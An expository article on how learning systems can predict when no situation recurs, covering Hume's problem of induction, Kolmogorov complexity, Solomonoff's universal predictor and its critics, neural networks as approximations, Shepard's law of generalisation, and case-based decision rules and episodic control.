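# Measuring intelligence and predicting from the past when situations never repeat

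## Predicting when no situation has occurred before

Learning systems usually predict what will follow a situation from what followed it in the past. This is a problem for researchers who study general-purpose learning systems, because a system that keeps a full record of everything it has seen and done is never in the same total situation twice, so it has no exact precedents to consult. Measuring intelligence raises a related difficulty, because a score has to rate learning systems across many different worlds, and in some of those worlds the past doesn't help predict the future.

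### Agent, environment, history and value

Both questions belong to the theory of reinforcement learning, which divides the world into an agent and an environment. The agent chooses actions, and after each one the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number indicating how well things are going. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) uses a standard example, a mobile robot with a camera in an unknown environment. Suppose this robot has to carry parcels around an office building. Its actions are to roll forward, turn left, turn right or put down a parcel. Each observation is a camera image, and the reward is positive when a parcel reaches the right desk and zero otherwise. The robot has no map, and it cannot start over because, as Hutter stresses, the real world has no reset.

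The history is the complete record of observations (o), rewards (r) and actions (a) up to now. At step t it is o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…oₜrₜ. An agent is a rule that assigns to each history an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. An environment is a rule that assigns to each history and action the probabilities of the next observation and reward. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposes a formal score for machine intelligence, does not restrict the agent's rule, so the agent can be a program or a person pushing buttons.

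An agent's value in an environment, written V, is its expected total reward there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many steps are counted. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps it trails by 900 to 936. Many researchers handle this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, which requires choosing the rate. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The parcel robot's environment would qualify if, for example, the first delivery earned ½, the second ¼, and so on.

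### Three things that may never repeat

"Never repeats" can refer to the history, to the observations or to the rules of the environment, and each raises a different problem for a learner.

An agent's complete history never recurs in any environment, because it gets longer at every step. This holds even for a robot that faces a blank wall forever. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the set of possible histories is infinite even when the agent has finitely many actions and observations. Both facts follow from how the agent keeps its records, and neither implies that the world is irregular.

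Observations also fail to recur because sensors can be so detailed. A black-and-white camera with only 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, a number with more than 3,000 digits. *Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Many Sensors and Actuators* (2011) describes the same growth for a robot with yes-or-no feature detectors. Each extra detector doubles the number of combinations, so a method that learns about every combination separately soon becomes impractical. Observations recur often with a coarser sensor, but how coarse it should be depends on the task. Hutter points out that small differences between images are irrelevant to someone driving a car but may distinguish an original from a copy for someone buying a painting.

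The rules themselves may also change. A process is stationary if its probabilities do not change with time. Tossing a coin that lands heads with probability 0.5 every time is a stationary process, however irregular the results look. If someone swaps the coin after toss 500 for one that lands heads nine times in ten, the process is non-stationary. The robot faces the same problem if the tenants of its building exchange desks overnight. The corridors look the same, but if the robot relies on what it learned yesterday, it will deliver parcels to the wrong people.

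A learner cannot always tell whether the rules have changed. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a stationary environment can look non-stationary to an agent that sees only part of it, as when several agents learn at once without seeing each other's learning. If a second robot is working out its own routes, the traffic in the corridors will shift in ways the first robot cannot explain.

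Even when the rules hold steady, the agent may be unable to return to a situation. Majeed calls the real world non-ergodic, meaning roughly that nobody can revisit every situation infinitely often. Li (2025), in *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, uses the word more strictly, for a stationary process in which one run need not sample all the possibilities in their overall proportions. For example, if someone picks one of two differently weighted coins and tosses it for ever, the probabilities never change, but the tosses reveal nothing about the other coin. Li separates this from path dependence, where the agent's own earlier choices limit what it can observe later, as when a robot never takes the lift and so never finds out where it goes.

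### Why counting fails on histories

The simplest way to estimate a probability is to count. If an agent has taken an action in a given situation before, the estimated probability of an outcome is the fraction of those times that the outcome followed.

Estimating probabilities from past frequencies fails when each situation is a complete history. An agent with nothing to decide might receive one binary observation per step, such as whether a corridor light is on or off. After 20 steps there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories, and an agent with a single life meets at most one of them. It has never been at that history before, so the number of past visits and the number of times each outcome followed are both zero, and the estimate is zero divided by zero. More experience does not help, because after 30 steps there are 1,073,741,824 possible histories and the agent has still met only one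 of that length. If the agent also has four actions and receives a binary reward, there are already about 3 × 10²³ possible histories after 20 steps.

Even letting the agent restart would help little. If the light behaved like a fair coin, the agent would need about a million restarts, on average, to see one particular 20-step history again. In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) makes the point using the equations that define value. They define a history's value in terms of the values of longer, and therefore different, histories, which rules out any learning algorithm that relies on how often the agent has visited each history.

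To predict by counting, an agent must ignore part of its history. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head is the best guess, since it comes up half the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps a tally will notice after a while and change the guess. This player treats the fiftieth toss as the same situation as the first, although the histories before them are different. Grouping histories into states, which can recur, is a systematic way to decide what to ignore. But that decision can be wrong. If someone swaps the coins halfway through, the old tally becomes a bad guide, and nothing in the tosses recorded so far guarantees that this will not happen.

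### Hume's problem of induction

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the general form of this worry in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and, more briefly, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). In his example, a person who has found bread nourishing in the past expects another loaf of the same colour and consistency to nourish too. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, Hume asks what argument leads from the past experience to the expectation, since past experience gives certain information only about the objects and period it covered. All inferences from experience, he writes, "suppose, as their foundation, that the future will resemble the past".

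Hume allows two kinds of argument, and neither can prove the supposition that the future will resemble the past. A demonstration, as in geometry, would have to show that the opposite is a contradiction, but one can conceive without contradiction of a change in the course of nature, such as trees that flourish in December and decay in June. An argument from experience would be that the future has always resembled the past and so will continue to, but this assumes the very thing in question. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, calls this supposition the Uniformity Principle.

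Hume's argument covers the swapped coin as well as the fresh loaf. He remarks that the hidden nature of things might change "without any change in their sensible qualities", so an agent could meet the same appearances again and still be wrong about what follows. He also saw that resemblance supports a prediction only when experience backs it. He writes that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same because they look alike.

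Hume kept making predictions despite this argument. He says he was quite satisfied as an agent but, as a philosopher, wanted to know the foundation for them. He explained them by custom. After seeing two things together many times, the mind comes to expect one when it meets the other. Philosophers still disagree about how much his argument undermines prediction. In one reply that Henderson surveys, they try to prove, by reasoning alone, only that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Hume's point about contradictions does not rule this out, because a probable conclusion is compatible with the opposite happening. But such a proof needs probabilities for the different courses that nature might take, and some of these must be assigned before there is any evidence.

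### Simplicity as an assumption

A number-sequence puzzle shows what choosing those probabilities involves. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. The usual reason for preferring 10 is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. A theory of prediction based on this principle needs a measure of simplicity.

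The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of 1,000 alternating bits, 010101 and so on, can be produced by a short program that prints "01" five hundred times. For a record of 1,000 coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than 1,000 bits, because the program has to contain more or less the whole record. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can have a program that short. Fair coin flips are as likely to produce the alternating string as any other particular string of 1,000 bits, but it differs from most of them in having a short description.

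The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The reference machine is the universal computer, one able to run any program, on which we measure K. A translator program lets one reference machine simulate another, so switching machines can add at most the length of the translator to the complexity of any object. Legg and Hutter expect the translator to be short for reasonable machines. But someone could build a universal machine that prints one record of 1,000 coin flips in response to a one-bit program, and on that machine the record would count as extremely simple. K is also not computable, meaning that no algorithm finds it for every string, so anyone who uses it has to approximate it.

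An environment also has a Kolmogorov complexity if a program can compute its probabilities. This complexity, K, depends on the environment's rule rather than its output. An environment that tosses a fair coin at every step is simple because its rule takes only a few words to state, whereas one that plays back a fixed record of 1,000 flips is complex. The simplicity weight of an environment is 2⁻ᴷ, which halves with each extra bit of program length. An environment whose shortest program has 20 bits therefore weighs 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program has 30.

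For the parcel robot, the rule "the mail-room door opens at every push" then gets more weight than "the mail-room door opens at every push except the fortieth", because the exception takes extra bits to write down. After 39 successful pushes, both rules fit the entire history. An agent that uses simplicity weights as its initial probabilities will still predict that the door will open, although it has never had that exact history before. This doesn't answer Hume's question, because the agent assumes that simpler rules are more likely and has no proof of it.

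### Which environments a score should count

Anyone who designs a score for intelligence faces the same choice as the agent. Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Value measures an agent's success in one environment. To get a single number, the designer has to take a weighted sum of the agent's values across environments, which means deciding which environments to include and how much each should count.

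Legg and Hutter include all computable environments that meet their limit on total reward. A wider class would contain environments in which no computer could run a test, and most of its members would have little structure for an agent to learn. Their class is still infinite, so equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and some environments must therefore get more weight than others.

A game from the same paper shows how the choice of weights can determine which agent does better. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" If the player says yes, the player gets the note; otherwise the questioner keeps it. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player will be saying yes every time. But the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13, and the player doesn't know this. A dim player who says no in that round survives by luck.

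Suppose that a score covers just two environments, this one and a harmless version without the gun, and that value is simply money collected. The player who always says yes earns $200 in the harmless game and $120 in the deadly one. The player who says no only in round 13 earns $190 in both. Always saying yes therefore scores higher only if the harmless game weighs more than seven times as much as the deadly one. Under equal weights, the player who says no in round 13 wins. Under simplicity weights, the player who always says yes wins if describing the gun takes at least three extra bits, since three bits make the ratio eight to one. The first twelve rounds are identical in both games, so neither player has any evidence about which game they are in. If a score gives equal weight to every possible environment, including those that punish a "no", these advantages cancel out and all methods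 do equally well, which is the no-free-lunch result.

Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward agents on average for applying Occam's razor correctly, even though doing so leads to failure in some environments. They therefore weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. The two can be quite different, because an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy. Hutter states a weaker requirement, that an environment must have some structure or pattern for an agent to do well in it. Most people would accept this, but it does not determine which patterns should count or how much weight each should get.

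## Solomonoff's predictor and sequences that never repeat

An agent can do well only if its environment contains some pattern, but it still has to decide which patterns to look for. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, published a method of prediction that considers every pattern a computer program can generate. No computer can carry out the method exactly, so researchers compare practical methods to it as an ideal. Some now ask whether large neural networks approximate it.

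### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. It starts with every program that the reference machine can run and gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. It discards every program whose output contradicts the sequence so far. It then adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print 1 next and, separately, those that print 0 next. The probability of each symbol is its share of the total.

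A program's weight is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Hutter defines M(x) as the probability that the machine's output starts with the sequence x when its input is a series of coin flips. This equals the total weight of the programs whose output starts with x.

Suppose the sequence is 0, 1, 0. The shortest program that continues it with a 1 has 3 bits (perhaps it alternates 0 and 1 forever), and the shortest that continues it with a 0 has 6. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/64, so the odds are 8 to 1 and the method predicts a 1 with probability 8/9. Real programs are longer than this, and a full calculation would also include all the longer programs that predict either symbol. If the next symbol is 0, the method permanently discards the 3-bit program. The method doesn't require any record of what followed 0, 1, 0 on earlier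 occasions.

The programs in this example print fixed sequences, but the method also works for processes that involve chance, such as a biased coin. The predictor can average the predictions of all computable processes, giving each process its simplicity weight and adjusting the weights as evidence comes in. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains that this average agrees with M up to a constant factor.

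### Predicting a sequence with no repeated symbol

In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., no number appears twice, so a learner that tallies what followed each number will always find an empty tally for the current one. The sequence is still easy to predict, because a very short program generates it by printing a number, adding one and repeating. A program that counts to 40 and then prints something else gets less weight because it is longer, as does the rule that the mail-room door opens at every push except the fortieth. Coin flips are the opposite case, because the same two outcomes recur constantly but nobody can predict which comes next.

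Rathmanner and Hutter give a formula for the simplest sequence, an unbroken run of 1s. After n ones, the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾, up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. This probability does not fall smoothly as n grows. It is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million is easier to describe, so a program that prints a 0 after exactly that many ones can be shorter. Both probabilities are tiny, and the sum of the probabilities over all n is finite.

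### The convergence theorem

Solomonoff also proved a limit on the method's total error. Let μ be the process that really generates the sequence. At each step, take the difference between the probability of a 0 according to M and the probability according to μ, given the same history, and square it. Sₙ is the average of this squared error at step n over the histories that μ might produce. For binary sequences, *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, by Vitányi and Li, gives the theorem as

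S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2.

If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits, the total is at most 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 34.7, over infinitely many steps. Rathmanner and Hutter add up the errors for both symbols, so their bound is twice as large, plus a constant. Because the total is finite, the errors shrink towards zero. M's probability differs from the true one by 0.1 or more at fewer than 3,500 steps on average, but the theorem does not determine when those steps come. With a fair coin, M's predictions approach ½, and the individual tosses remain unpredictable.

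The proof relies on a property called dominance. M includes the true process μ with a weight of about 2^(−K(μ)), so it gives any sequence at least about that fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Suppose μ always produces one fixed sequence with a complexity of 100 bits. Each time M gives even odds for the next step, its probability for the sequence halves, while μ's stays at 1. This can happen only about 100 times before M's probability reaches its lower limit of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The full proof extends this reasoning to processes that involve chance and converts the result into a bound on squared errors.

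The theorem does not assume that successive symbols are independent or that the process is stationary. If someone swaps a coin after toss 500, the swap is part of μ, and describing it adds some bits to K(μ). But the bound is informative only when the sequence is long compared with its complexity. If K(μ) is a million bits, the theorem allows a total squared error of about 347,000, so it does not constrain the first thousand predictions. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter calls the theorem the key result justifying the method for long sequences of low complexity.

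A history can also make later predictions much easier than this bound suggests. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats one image forever, where the image takes about a million bits to describe. After the image has appeared once, a short program can generate the rest by copying it. They give a second bound, for the errors still to come, that depends on the complexity of μ given the history so far, and in this example it is small. If the future has little to do with the past, the history does not help to describe μ, and the bound stays almost as high as at the start. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the method does not assume Hume's principle that the future will resemble the past, because the bound depends on how much it does. They still assume that μ is computable.

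### Limits of the theorem

The predictor is not computable. A program that has printed 0, 1, 0 and is still running might print another symbol in a second or never, and no algorithm can always tell which. Running more programs for longer gives better and better lower bounds on M(x), but a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff induction* that no algorithm can approach this ratio steadily from below. Estimates of the ratio eventually converge, but there is no general way to know how close they are.

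No computable method could replace Solomonoff's predictor, as Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of ½ or less. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Every computable approximation to Solomonoff's method must therefore fail on some computable sequences.

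Rathmanner and Hutter reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. A complete search of all possible continuations would produce perfect chess. No computer will ever perform one, but approximations were good enough to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains how one could predict sequences efficiently if one could feasibly estimate a version of Kolmogorov complexity that limits running time.

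The true process must also be computable. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a very weak assumption, because every physical system we know of is computable. They add that if any computable predictor does well on an incomputable process, such as a coin whose exact bias no program can calculate, M does well too. Sterkenburg answers that computability is still an assumption about the world and is hard to evaluate. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who wrote that, to his knowledge, nature is not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians".

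Both M and K(μ) depend on the reference machine. On a different machine, the shortest program that continues 0, 1, 0 with a 0 might be 3 bits long, and the shortest that continues it with a 1 might be 6. The predicted probability of a 1 would then be 1/9 instead of 8/9. Leike notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that the choice of machine is the only free parameter in M and changes the error bound only by a constant. But the constant can be large. If translating between two machines takes 200 bits, a process with a complexity of 100 bits on one may have a complexity of 300 on the other, which raises the bound from 34.7 to 104.

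Rathmanner and Hutter propose using only "natural" machines, which have no extreme built-in preferences. One test of naturalness is whether a short program can translate from the machine to a standard one, but they admit that there is no generally agreed standard machine and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. The choice matters less for exact predictors, because those based on different machines all approach the true probabilities in the end. Neth objects in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that different computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, so defenders of the method cannot both appeal to convergence and offer something that people can use.

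### Whether the theorem justifies Occam's razor

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff's method justifies Occam's razor, starting from an assumption that seems unrelated to simplicity. If a program of at most 10 bits generates the world, and all 1,024 strings of 10 bits are equally likely, then a 3-bit program begins 128 of those strings, because any 7 bits can follow it without changing what it does. A 6-bit program begins only 16. The odds are therefore 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter program, and they stay the same if the maximum length is 1,000 bits. In *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Hutter goes further and describes science itself as the application of Occam's razor. He claims that simple explanations of real-world phenomena are more likely to lead to correct predictions.

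Sterkenburg replies that the convergence theorem doesn't depend on the preference for simplicity. The proof needs only dominance, and a mixture has that property as long as every process has some positive weight. One could instead list the processes in an arbitrary order and give them weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The predictions would still converge on the truth, but the error bounds would change. If a process with a complexity of 100 bits came third, its bound would be about 1 instead of 34.7, and if one with a complexity of 10 bits came 200th, its bound would be about 69 instead of 3.5.

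Simplicity weights would do better than this list if the true process were the simple one, and worse if it were the complex one. Recommending them because they lead to smaller errors therefore requires already believing that the true process is probably simple, which is the belief the argument was meant to justify. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard and colleagues, 2023) summarises Sterkenburg's earlier work as concluding that such arguments reduce to the assumption of computability.

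The counting argument also depends on treating each bit of a program as a fair coin flip. Suppose the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten. A program of ten 1s then has a probability of about 35%, and a program of three 0s has a probability of 0.1%, so the longer program gets far more weight. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that, across all universal machines, biased coins still produce the same family of predictors as fair ones. A predictor that favours short programs under one description may therefore not favour them under another.

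One reply is that simplicity weights already allow for most of the alternatives. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that any other reasonable weights give bounds that are about the same or weaker. If a short program can generate the list, then that program and the number 3 give a short description of the third process on it. A process with a complexity of 100 bits can come third only if the list takes nearly 100 bits to describe. But complexity is relative to a reference machine, and the same process is simple on a machine that already contains the list. The reply therefore works only if some machines are better starting points than others.

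Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept much of this criticism. They agree that "simplicity" can describe any preference if we can choose any language. They also argue that the past success of simple theories cannot justify preferring them, and illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature has a fixed response to each of 19 inputs, chosen from 19 possible responses, and survives a day only if its response equals that day's input. If the first generation contains every combination of responses equally often, creatures that survive three different inputs still have only a 1 in 19 chance of surviving a new one. Selection produces creatures that do better than chance on new inputs only if the initial population already favours some combinations over others.

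Ebtekar and colleagues therefore replace simplicity with accessibility, which depends on what information the observer already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a copy of the play can specify it in a few words. Ebtekar and colleagues give the reference machine access to all the observer's information and favour programs that are short on that machine. Their theorem compares this predictor with any rival by log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome falls. The rival's total loss can be lower by at most a constant plus the amount of information about the data that its program contains and the observer lacks. For example, a program that contains next year's sports results would have a lower loss when predicting them, but nobody can write that program now.

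This theorem holds for any data, even if the world is neither simple nor computable. But it guarantees only that no accessible rival will do much better, so if every accessible method predicts badly, this one may too. Sterkenburg's objection about computability still applies, because no one can use the supposedly best predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that it is not a practical algorithm and present it as the best possible predictor given unlimited computation.

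Sterkenburg gives his own, more limited defence of Occam's razor in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023). He argues that a learner should choose from a simple class of hypotheses because this gives guarantees about predictive accuracy, whether or not the truth is simple. With a small class, a hypothesis that fits the observed data well will probably fit new data about as well. Ebtekar and colleagues object that this does not determine which small class to use. Their example uses arithmetic modulo 19, with 4, 8 and 11 each mapping to themselves. A straight line through these points predicts that 0 also maps to itself, while a certain cubic fits the same points and predicts that 0 maps to 9. The line and the cubic belong to different classes, each containing 361 functions. A learner who chose the wrong class would probably find that no function in it fit as more data came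 in, but would have no guarantee of having chosen well at the start.

### Neural networks as approximations

Modern language models also predict the next symbol of a sequence they have usually never seen. Grau-Moya and colleagues explicitly compared this with Solomonoff's method in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They trained neural networks to reduce their log loss on each next symbol in the output of random programs with limits on length and running time. A network that minimized this loss perfectly would give the same predictions as the weighted average of all the processes in its training data. If those processes were weighted by simplicity and the limits were gradually relaxed, its predictions would approach Solomonoff's.

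Ordinary networks may also be biased toward simple functions before any training. Mingard and colleagues (2025) chose a network's parameters at random and recorded which function it computed. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, with probabilities that roughly followed 2⁻ᴷ. Since K is not computable, they estimated it with a measure based on a standard compression algorithm. Ebtekar and colleagues cite further evidence that wide networks are biased toward functions that narrower networks can also compute. They caution that nobody yet knows whether this bias extends to all short programs, or how it affects practical training.

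Other recent work disagrees about how close the resemblance is. Wan and Mei argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) that it is close enough to count as approximation, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that it is not. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) finds no general mathematical equivalence between Solomonoff's method and the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and notes that the convergence theorem does not automatically carry over. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) instead builds the preference for short descriptions into training by relating a Transformer's weights to programs, and proves compression guarantees that hold in the limit.

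Even a very good approximation can lose the guarantee for individual processes. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average log loss exceeds the ideal by at most η bits in total. Its extra squared error is at most η ln 2 when averaged over all processes according to their training weights, but for a single process μ of complexity K it can be as large as η × 2ᴷ, up to a constant factor.

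Their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose that η is 0.001 and that the ideal predictor gives some history a probability of one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Replacing the next 1,048 predictions after that history with even odds would add less than 0.001 bits to the loss averaged over many processes. But for a process that always produces this history and then continues in a fixed way, all 1,048 of those predictions would be bad. Li and Teng suggest that this may help explain why language models do well on benchmarks overall but can fail on rare tasks. Their result is a theorem about what can happen, and they did not test language models for it. They also show that training on more examples of a rare type of task improves the guarantee for that type.

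The choice of reference machine also matters more for approximations. If a network learns from programs for one machine and is tested on processes weighted for another, Li and Teng's bound on the extra error includes η multiplied by 4ᶜ, where c is the largest difference in complexity between the two machines. A difference of 10 bits makes 4ᶜ about a million.

Sterkenburg doubts that calling a network an approximation to Solomonoff's method explains much. For any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and a set of limits under which the predictor counts as an approximation. He considers the match that Mingard and colleagues found with one type of compression interesting, but he takes it as evidence of a particular bias in those networks. Explaining why they predict well then requires finding out which kinds of data suit that bias.

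## Judging a new case by its resemblance to old ones

Solomonoff's method searches for rules that fit an entire history. People and animals often seem to predict more simply, by expecting a new situation to turn out like the most similar ones they remember. This requires a measure of similarity but no exact precedent. Psychologists have studied which measure people use, and economists and computer scientists have built decision rules based on similar past cases. Mathematicians have worked out when a learner that never meets the same input twice can still learn to predict.

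### Shepard's law of generalisation

In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), the American psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for how far a response to one stimulus carries over to others. Much of his evidence came from identification experiments, which Chater and Vitányi describe in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* (2003). A person or animal learns to give a different response to each of a few items, such as circles of different sizes. The experimenter then records how often each item draws the response that belongs to another. Shepard combined these frequencies into one measure of generalisation between two items a and b:

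G(a, b) = √[P(a|b) P(b|a) / (P(a|a) P(b|b))],

where P(a|b) is the probability of giving a's response to item b. If people identify each of two circles correctly 60% of the time and mistake each for the other 15% of the time, G is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25.

Shepard's law is that G falls exponentially with the psychological distance between the items. If G halves over one unit of distance, it falls to a quarter over two units and an eighth over three. Psychological distance can differ from physical distance, because equal steps in wavelength, for example, need not look equally large. Shepard therefore inferred the distances by ranking the pairs of items by how often people confuse them. His procedure places the items as points in a space with few dimensions so that, as far as possible, pairs that people confuse more often are closer together. Because it uses only the ranking, it does not force the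 curve of G against distance to be exponential.

The curve was nevertheless close to exponential for speech sounds, circle sizes and colours. One of the data sets came from a 1956 experiment in which Norman Guttman and Harry Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking at a key lit in one colour, then counted how often they pecked when it was lit in other colours.

Shepard also offered an explanation. Suppose an animal falls ill after eating a berry. The animal can infer that the berry lies in a region of psychological space where everything causes illness, but it doesn't know where the region ends. Along a single dimension, such as size, the region is an interval. If the interval has length s and the first berry is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the probability that the interval also contains a second berry at distance x from the first is 1 − x/s, or zero if x is greater than s.

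The animal doesn't know s either, so it has to average over the possible lengths. If lengths of 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely, the probability that a second berry is also harmful is 0.42 at distance 1, 0.17 at distance 2 and 0.08 at distance 3. Each extra unit of distance reduces the probability to between 40% and 50% of its previous value, so the decline is roughly exponential. If the density of lengths is instead proportional to s × e^(−λs), the probability at distance x is exactly e^(−λx). Shepard found that the curve stays close to exponential under various other assumptions about the size of the region.

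Chater and Vitányi discuss several objections to Shepard's law. In many identification experiments, confusions follow e^(−d²) instead, where d is the distance. This curve is almost flat at very short distances and later drops faster. They suggest that it appears when people have trouble perceiving the difference between items, and that Shepard's law holds when perception is not the main difficulty. Another objection is that distance is the same in both directions, but people mistake complex things for simple ones more often than the reverse. For example, they remember a winding street plan as a set of right angles.

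They also point out that the experiments mainly measure how often people confuse two items, while Shepard's derivation is about whether two items share a property. The pigeon experiment comes closer to the question Shepard addressed, since a bird may be able to tell a new colour from the old one and still expect food.

### Distance as program length

Shepard's law treats each item as a point in a space. This works for circles, but Chater and Vitányi doubt that a point can represent a line of Shakespeare, or a bird with a yellow beak and orange claws. They replace the distance between points with information distance, the length of the shortest programs that turn each item into the other. A photograph and its negative differ in every pixel, so they are as far apart as possible when distance is measured by counting differing pixels. But a very short program can reverse all the pixels, so their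 information distance is small.

The program that turns a into b can differ greatly in length from the one that turns b into a. Deleting a long text takes a short program, but producing it from nothing may take a very long one. Chater and Vitányi therefore define information distance as the sum of the two lengths. If it takes 5 bits to turn a into b and 25 bits to turn b into a, the information distance is 30 bits.

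They then derive an exponential law by assuming that a program can compute the probability of every response. Given item a, we can specify response b by writing down this program and then using a code that gives likely responses short code words. In the best such code, a response with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. The whole description cannot be shorter than the shortest program that turns a into b, so the probability of responding b cannot be much higher than 2 to the power of minus that program's length.

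The opposite bound holds only for typical responses. A short program can produce a very improbable response, just as it can print a million heads in a row, but such responses are rare for the same reason that short programs can produce few records of coin flips. For typical responses, the probability of confusion is therefore close to 2^(−L), where L is the program length, and G is close to 2^(−D/2), where D is the information distance.

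"Close" allows for a constant factor that depends on how complex the person's pattern of responses is. If describing that pattern took only 20 bits, the upper and lower bounds on a probability of confusion would differ by a factor of about a million. The result therefore constrains G only when distances differ by many more bits than the description takes. It also applies to almost all pairs only as the items become more complex, whereas much of Shepard's data comes from simple stimuli. Chater and Vitányi suggest testing the law on complicated pictures and language. They leave open whether information distance can explain why similar things tend to share properties, which is what a learner needs to know to predict.

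### Choosing an act from similar cases

Similarity can also guide decisions. The usual theory of rational choice has people list the possible states of the world and assign probabilities to them, which is hard in an unfamiliar situation. In *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler instead describe a decision-maker who relies on remembered cases. Each case consists of a problem, the act chosen and the result. For a new problem p, the decision-maker gives each act the score

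U(act) = Σ s(p, q) u(r).

The sum covers every case in which the decision-maker chose that act. In each case, q is the old problem and r is the result. The number s(p, q) measures how similar problems p and q are, and u(r) measures how good the result was. The decision-maker chooses the act with the highest score.

Suppose the parcel robot has to reach an office it has never visited, by either the lift or a ramp, and it remembers three deliveries.

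| Earlier delivery | Act | Similarity | Value of result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office next door | Lift | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Office two floors up | Lift | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Office across the courtyard | Ramp | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 |

The lift scores 3.2 + 1.8 = 5.0 and the ramp scores 4.0, so the robot takes the lift. If it rated the courtyard case's similarity at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the ramp would score 5.6 and the robot would take the ramp. The lift's score is also higher because it was chosen twice. Gilboa and Schmeidler consider another version of the rule, which divides each act's score by its total similarity. The lift then averages 5.0/1.4, or about 3.6, and the ramp averages 8, so the robot takes the ramp.

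An act the robot has never tried scores zero. The robot will not try a third route, however good, while the lift or the ramp has a positive score, but it would if both scores were negative. The zero point is therefore the decision-maker's standard for a satisfactory result, and a decision-maker with a higher standard explores more.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions behaves as if they used such a similarity function. But the theorem doesn't show whether that function predicts accurately. Two people with the same memories can both follow the rule and make different choices because they judge similarity differently.

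### Agents that look up similar situations

Some reinforcement-learning agents use a comparable rule, called episodic control. Máté Lengyel and Peter Dayan argued for this approach in 2008. They found that it can outperform learning a model of the environment when data are scarce, according to *Model-Free Episodic Control with Online State Aggregation* (Pinto, 2020). In 2016 Charles Blundell and colleagues published an agent of this type, called *Model-Free Episodic Control*, that plays Atari games.

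For each possible action, the agent stores the situations in which it took that action and the total reward that followed each one. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar stored situations for each action, averages their totals and usually takes the action with the highest average. If it has already stored exactly the same situation for an action, it uses that total instead. In *Neural Episodic Control* (2017), Alexander Pritzel and colleagues gave more similar situations more weight and used a neural network to learn the features by which the agent compares situations.

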